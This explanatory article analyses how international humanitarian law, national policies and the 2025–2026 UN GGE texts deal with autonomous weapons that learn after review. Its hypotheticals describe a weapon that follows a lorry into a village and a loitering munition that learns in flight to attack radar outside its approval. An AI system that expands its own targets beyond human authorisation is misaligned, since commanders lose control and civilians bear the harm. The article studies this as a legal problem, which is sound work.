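A weapon review determines whether a state could use the weapon lawfully at all. A commander then has to judge each attack, mainly under three principles. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians.

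Commanders have to apply these principles before an attack, so they need a forecast of its effects. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy an ammunition lorry on an empty road at three in the morning, and expects no harm to civilians. The weapon has learned that parked lorries are easier to hit, so it follows the lorry until it stops in a village at seven, and attacks it there. The lorry is still a lawful target, but the commander did not assess the risk to civilians of attacking it in the village.

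The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment when people can assess whether the attack is lawful. States and lawyers disagree about this. If the ICRC is right, the legal assessment happens before the weapon learns anything in flight, so the commander must allow for that learning before activating it.

A target's status can also change in the meantime. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, whereas a tank is one almost all the time. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. If the weapon's recogniser is also learning, the commander has to forecast both what the lorry will be doing and how the weapon will classify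 it.

The law covers the harm that people expect and could reasonably foresee, so it does not require certainty. It concerns the effects of an attack more than each movement of the weapon. A guided bomb that adjusts its control gains on the way to a chosen aim point therefore raises little legal difficulty. But in the ICRC's view, a user who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing which civilian objects might trigger it is launching an indiscriminate attack, much like someone firing blind.

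### Who answers for what a weapon has learned?

People, not machines, carry legal responsibility for an attack. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), includes this principle. Under the draft, states must ensure that individuals are accountable for how they use these weapons and have ways to investigate possible violations of the law.

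The principle does not settle who is at fault when a weapon acts on something it learned after its last inspection. Suppose a drone mistakenly attacks a farm lorry carrying long pipes. If the crew's briefing warned of this mistake and the commander sent the drone over farmland anyway, the commander could hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable. If nobody told the commander that the drone had changed, investigators would look at the people who fielded it without a way to report changes.

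In the hardest case, no one involved could have foreseen what the drone learned. War crimes generally require some degree of intent or knowledge, so a court might find no individual guilty, although the state could still be responsible for the attack. A lawyer could argue that the users were at fault for using a weapon whose changes nobody could foresee. That argument is convincing if the users knew the weapon could learn new targets in flight, but much less convincing if engineers had told them, on good evidence, that it could not.

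### A new ban or the existing law?

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Existing law already bans weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that users may be unable to do either if machine learning can change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful in any attack.

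The ICRC argues that a new ban is needed even if these weapons are already unlawful, because developers and users need clear limits and existing protections could weaken in practice if each military interprets them for itself. It also prefers that states act early, as they did in the 1990s when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. States at first only restricted anti-personnel mines, and banned them after the mines had injured many civilians.

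By contrast, Russia's representative said that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or bans, according to the United Nations' September 2026 transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He argued that international law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough.

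This argument has some merit. A weapon that learned to recognise ambulances might protect civilians better than one whose behaviour is locked, and a badly worded ban could prohibit it. Existing law is also flexible, because it applies to a weapon's effects whatever technology produces them.

Supporters and opponents of a ban both accept that the law already forbids using a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. They disagree mostly about who should decide whether a particular weapon fits that description. At present each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, so existing law is easier to defend for what it forbids than for how it is enforced. A ban would improve enforcement only if states also agreed on how to test for predictability. The ICRC's proposal depends on the word "sufficiently", and states could disagree for years about how much is sufficient.

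The ICRC's proposed ban would also not cover many weapons that change themselves. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes navigation, so the ban would not affect the adaptive JDAM bomb. The ICRC's paper also does not address software that learns which targets to recommend to a commander.

### Four national approaches

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the January 2023 edition, if a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the weapon must go through testing and evaluation again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

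This requirement suits a retraining loop. Applied strictly, it would almost rule out in-service learning, because a weapon that changed after every engagement would need new tests each time. Its effect depends largely on what testers count as a change of operating state. The directive is policy rather than law, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, and its published guidance on weapon reviews covers modified weapons as well as new ones. JSP 936, its framework on dependable military AI, also makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the defence organisation. It therefore matters whether anyone tells those officers and the legal reviewers that a weapon has changed.

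In 2021 France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that France give up fully autonomous lethal weapons. It described these as weapons that can alter their own operating rules, particularly for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can act without any assessment by human commanders. The committee still considered partly autonomous weapons acceptable under certain conditions.

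China mentions learning most directly, but its test may exclude very few weapons. A paper it submitted to the UN in 2022 lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. One is "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. The others are that it is lethal, that it acts without human control throughout, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it kills indiscriminately. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch is acceptable however much it learns.

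Suppose a loitering weapon approved for use against one type of radar learns in flight to attack a second type. Under the American directive, reviewers would mainly check whether the changed weapon had been tested. French reviewers would check whether the second type of radar falls outside the framework that commanders set. Under China's criteria, the weapon could be acceptable because its operators can recall it, even if the change surprised them. Only the French reviewers would directly check whether the weapon had exceeded its authorisation, and their answer would depend on how precisely the authorisation was written.

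### How the UN text changed

The GGE on LAWS works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can weaken or block a proposal that most others support. It finished three years of work in September 2026 by adopting a report with elements for a possible future instrument.

| Version | Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | Predictability |
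|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | States should ensure that it cannot significantly modify mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning | Users should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately |
| July 2026 draft | Only a human can change target and mission parameters | Its operation should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
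| Report adopted in September 2026 | Paragraph 36(d) deals with mission parameters; Türkiye reads it as allowing autonomy within parameters that a person has authorised | No reference to predictability; people must be able to understand its anticipated effects |

The December draft came closest to a rule on self-modification, but it only set out what states "should" do, and it covered only changes that "significantly" modify the mission. The GGE on LAWS did not define mission parameters, which presumably include the area, the duration and the types of target. A weapon that extends its own patrol from 30 minutes to 33 has probably not changed its mission significantly, unless civilians enter the area in those three minutes, for example when a school opens its gates.

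Under a separate clause of the same draft, states should review a modification if it has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on the weapon's anticipated effects. This test depends on the modification's impact, not on who made it, so it could apply to a change that the weapon learned.

The July draft was stricter in some respects. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty, summarised paragraph 36 in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as ensuring that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described paragraph 39's requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and urged states to keep paragraph 32, which prohibited using these weapons if people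 could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.

On 3 September, a day before the session was due to end, the group's chair circulated a new draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that he had replaced terms such as "substantially", which he considered unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material". He had also changed paragraph 39 to require only that people can understand something, because it is difficult to ensure that they do.

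The final report left out the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also left out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames several governments, including Russia and the United States, for demanding changes that weakened widely supported provisions. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

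Planners lose less from these deletions than the list suggests. According to the United Nations, the chair told a later meeting that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye also described paragraph 32, among others, as reflecting existing obligations. The duty to foresee effects therefore seems to remain, although predictability as a quality of the weapon itself was deleted. The loss of traceability may matter more for weapons that learn, because investigators need records to find out whether a weapon had changed before a strike.

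Türkiye's statement is also the best guide to what paragraph 36(d) now allows. In the United Nations transcript, its representative says that the paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. On this reading, a drone authorised to attack one type of radar inside a square could learn a better search pattern, but could not add lorries to its targets. If its orders allow attacks on "any air defence equipment", it could learn a great deal about what belongs in that category without changing its mission.

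This is one state's interpretation, and others may read the paragraph more strictly. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also insisted that the report creates no new obligations. It understands the paragraph on legal reviews to mean that each state reviews weapons according to its existing duties. A state could therefore endorse the report without having to review what its weapons learn.

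The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may also leave reviewers unsure what counts as part of the weapon. It covers weapons and technical components "operating together" that can find, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, causing loss of life. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may be considerably broader. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts involved in an attack can change from moment to moment, so nobody may be able to say in advance exactly what the weapon consists of.

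Sari adds that states might have to review equipment that is not a weapon, merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. He is unsure whether the group intended this. The broader reading makes practical sense for learning systems. If a missile takes its targets from a shared analysis program that learns, the missile's effects can change even though its own software has not changed since the review.

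### Two more years of talks

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were full parties to the Convention, a majority of its full parties. In October, the diplomat due to chair the relevant committee proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A few days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

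The states at the conference that had to decide, which ended on 21 November, agreed only to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. They gave a group of experts two years to do it. The broadcaster CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

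Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Until states agree on binding rules, each will continue to decide for itself how much a weapon can learn before it needs another review.
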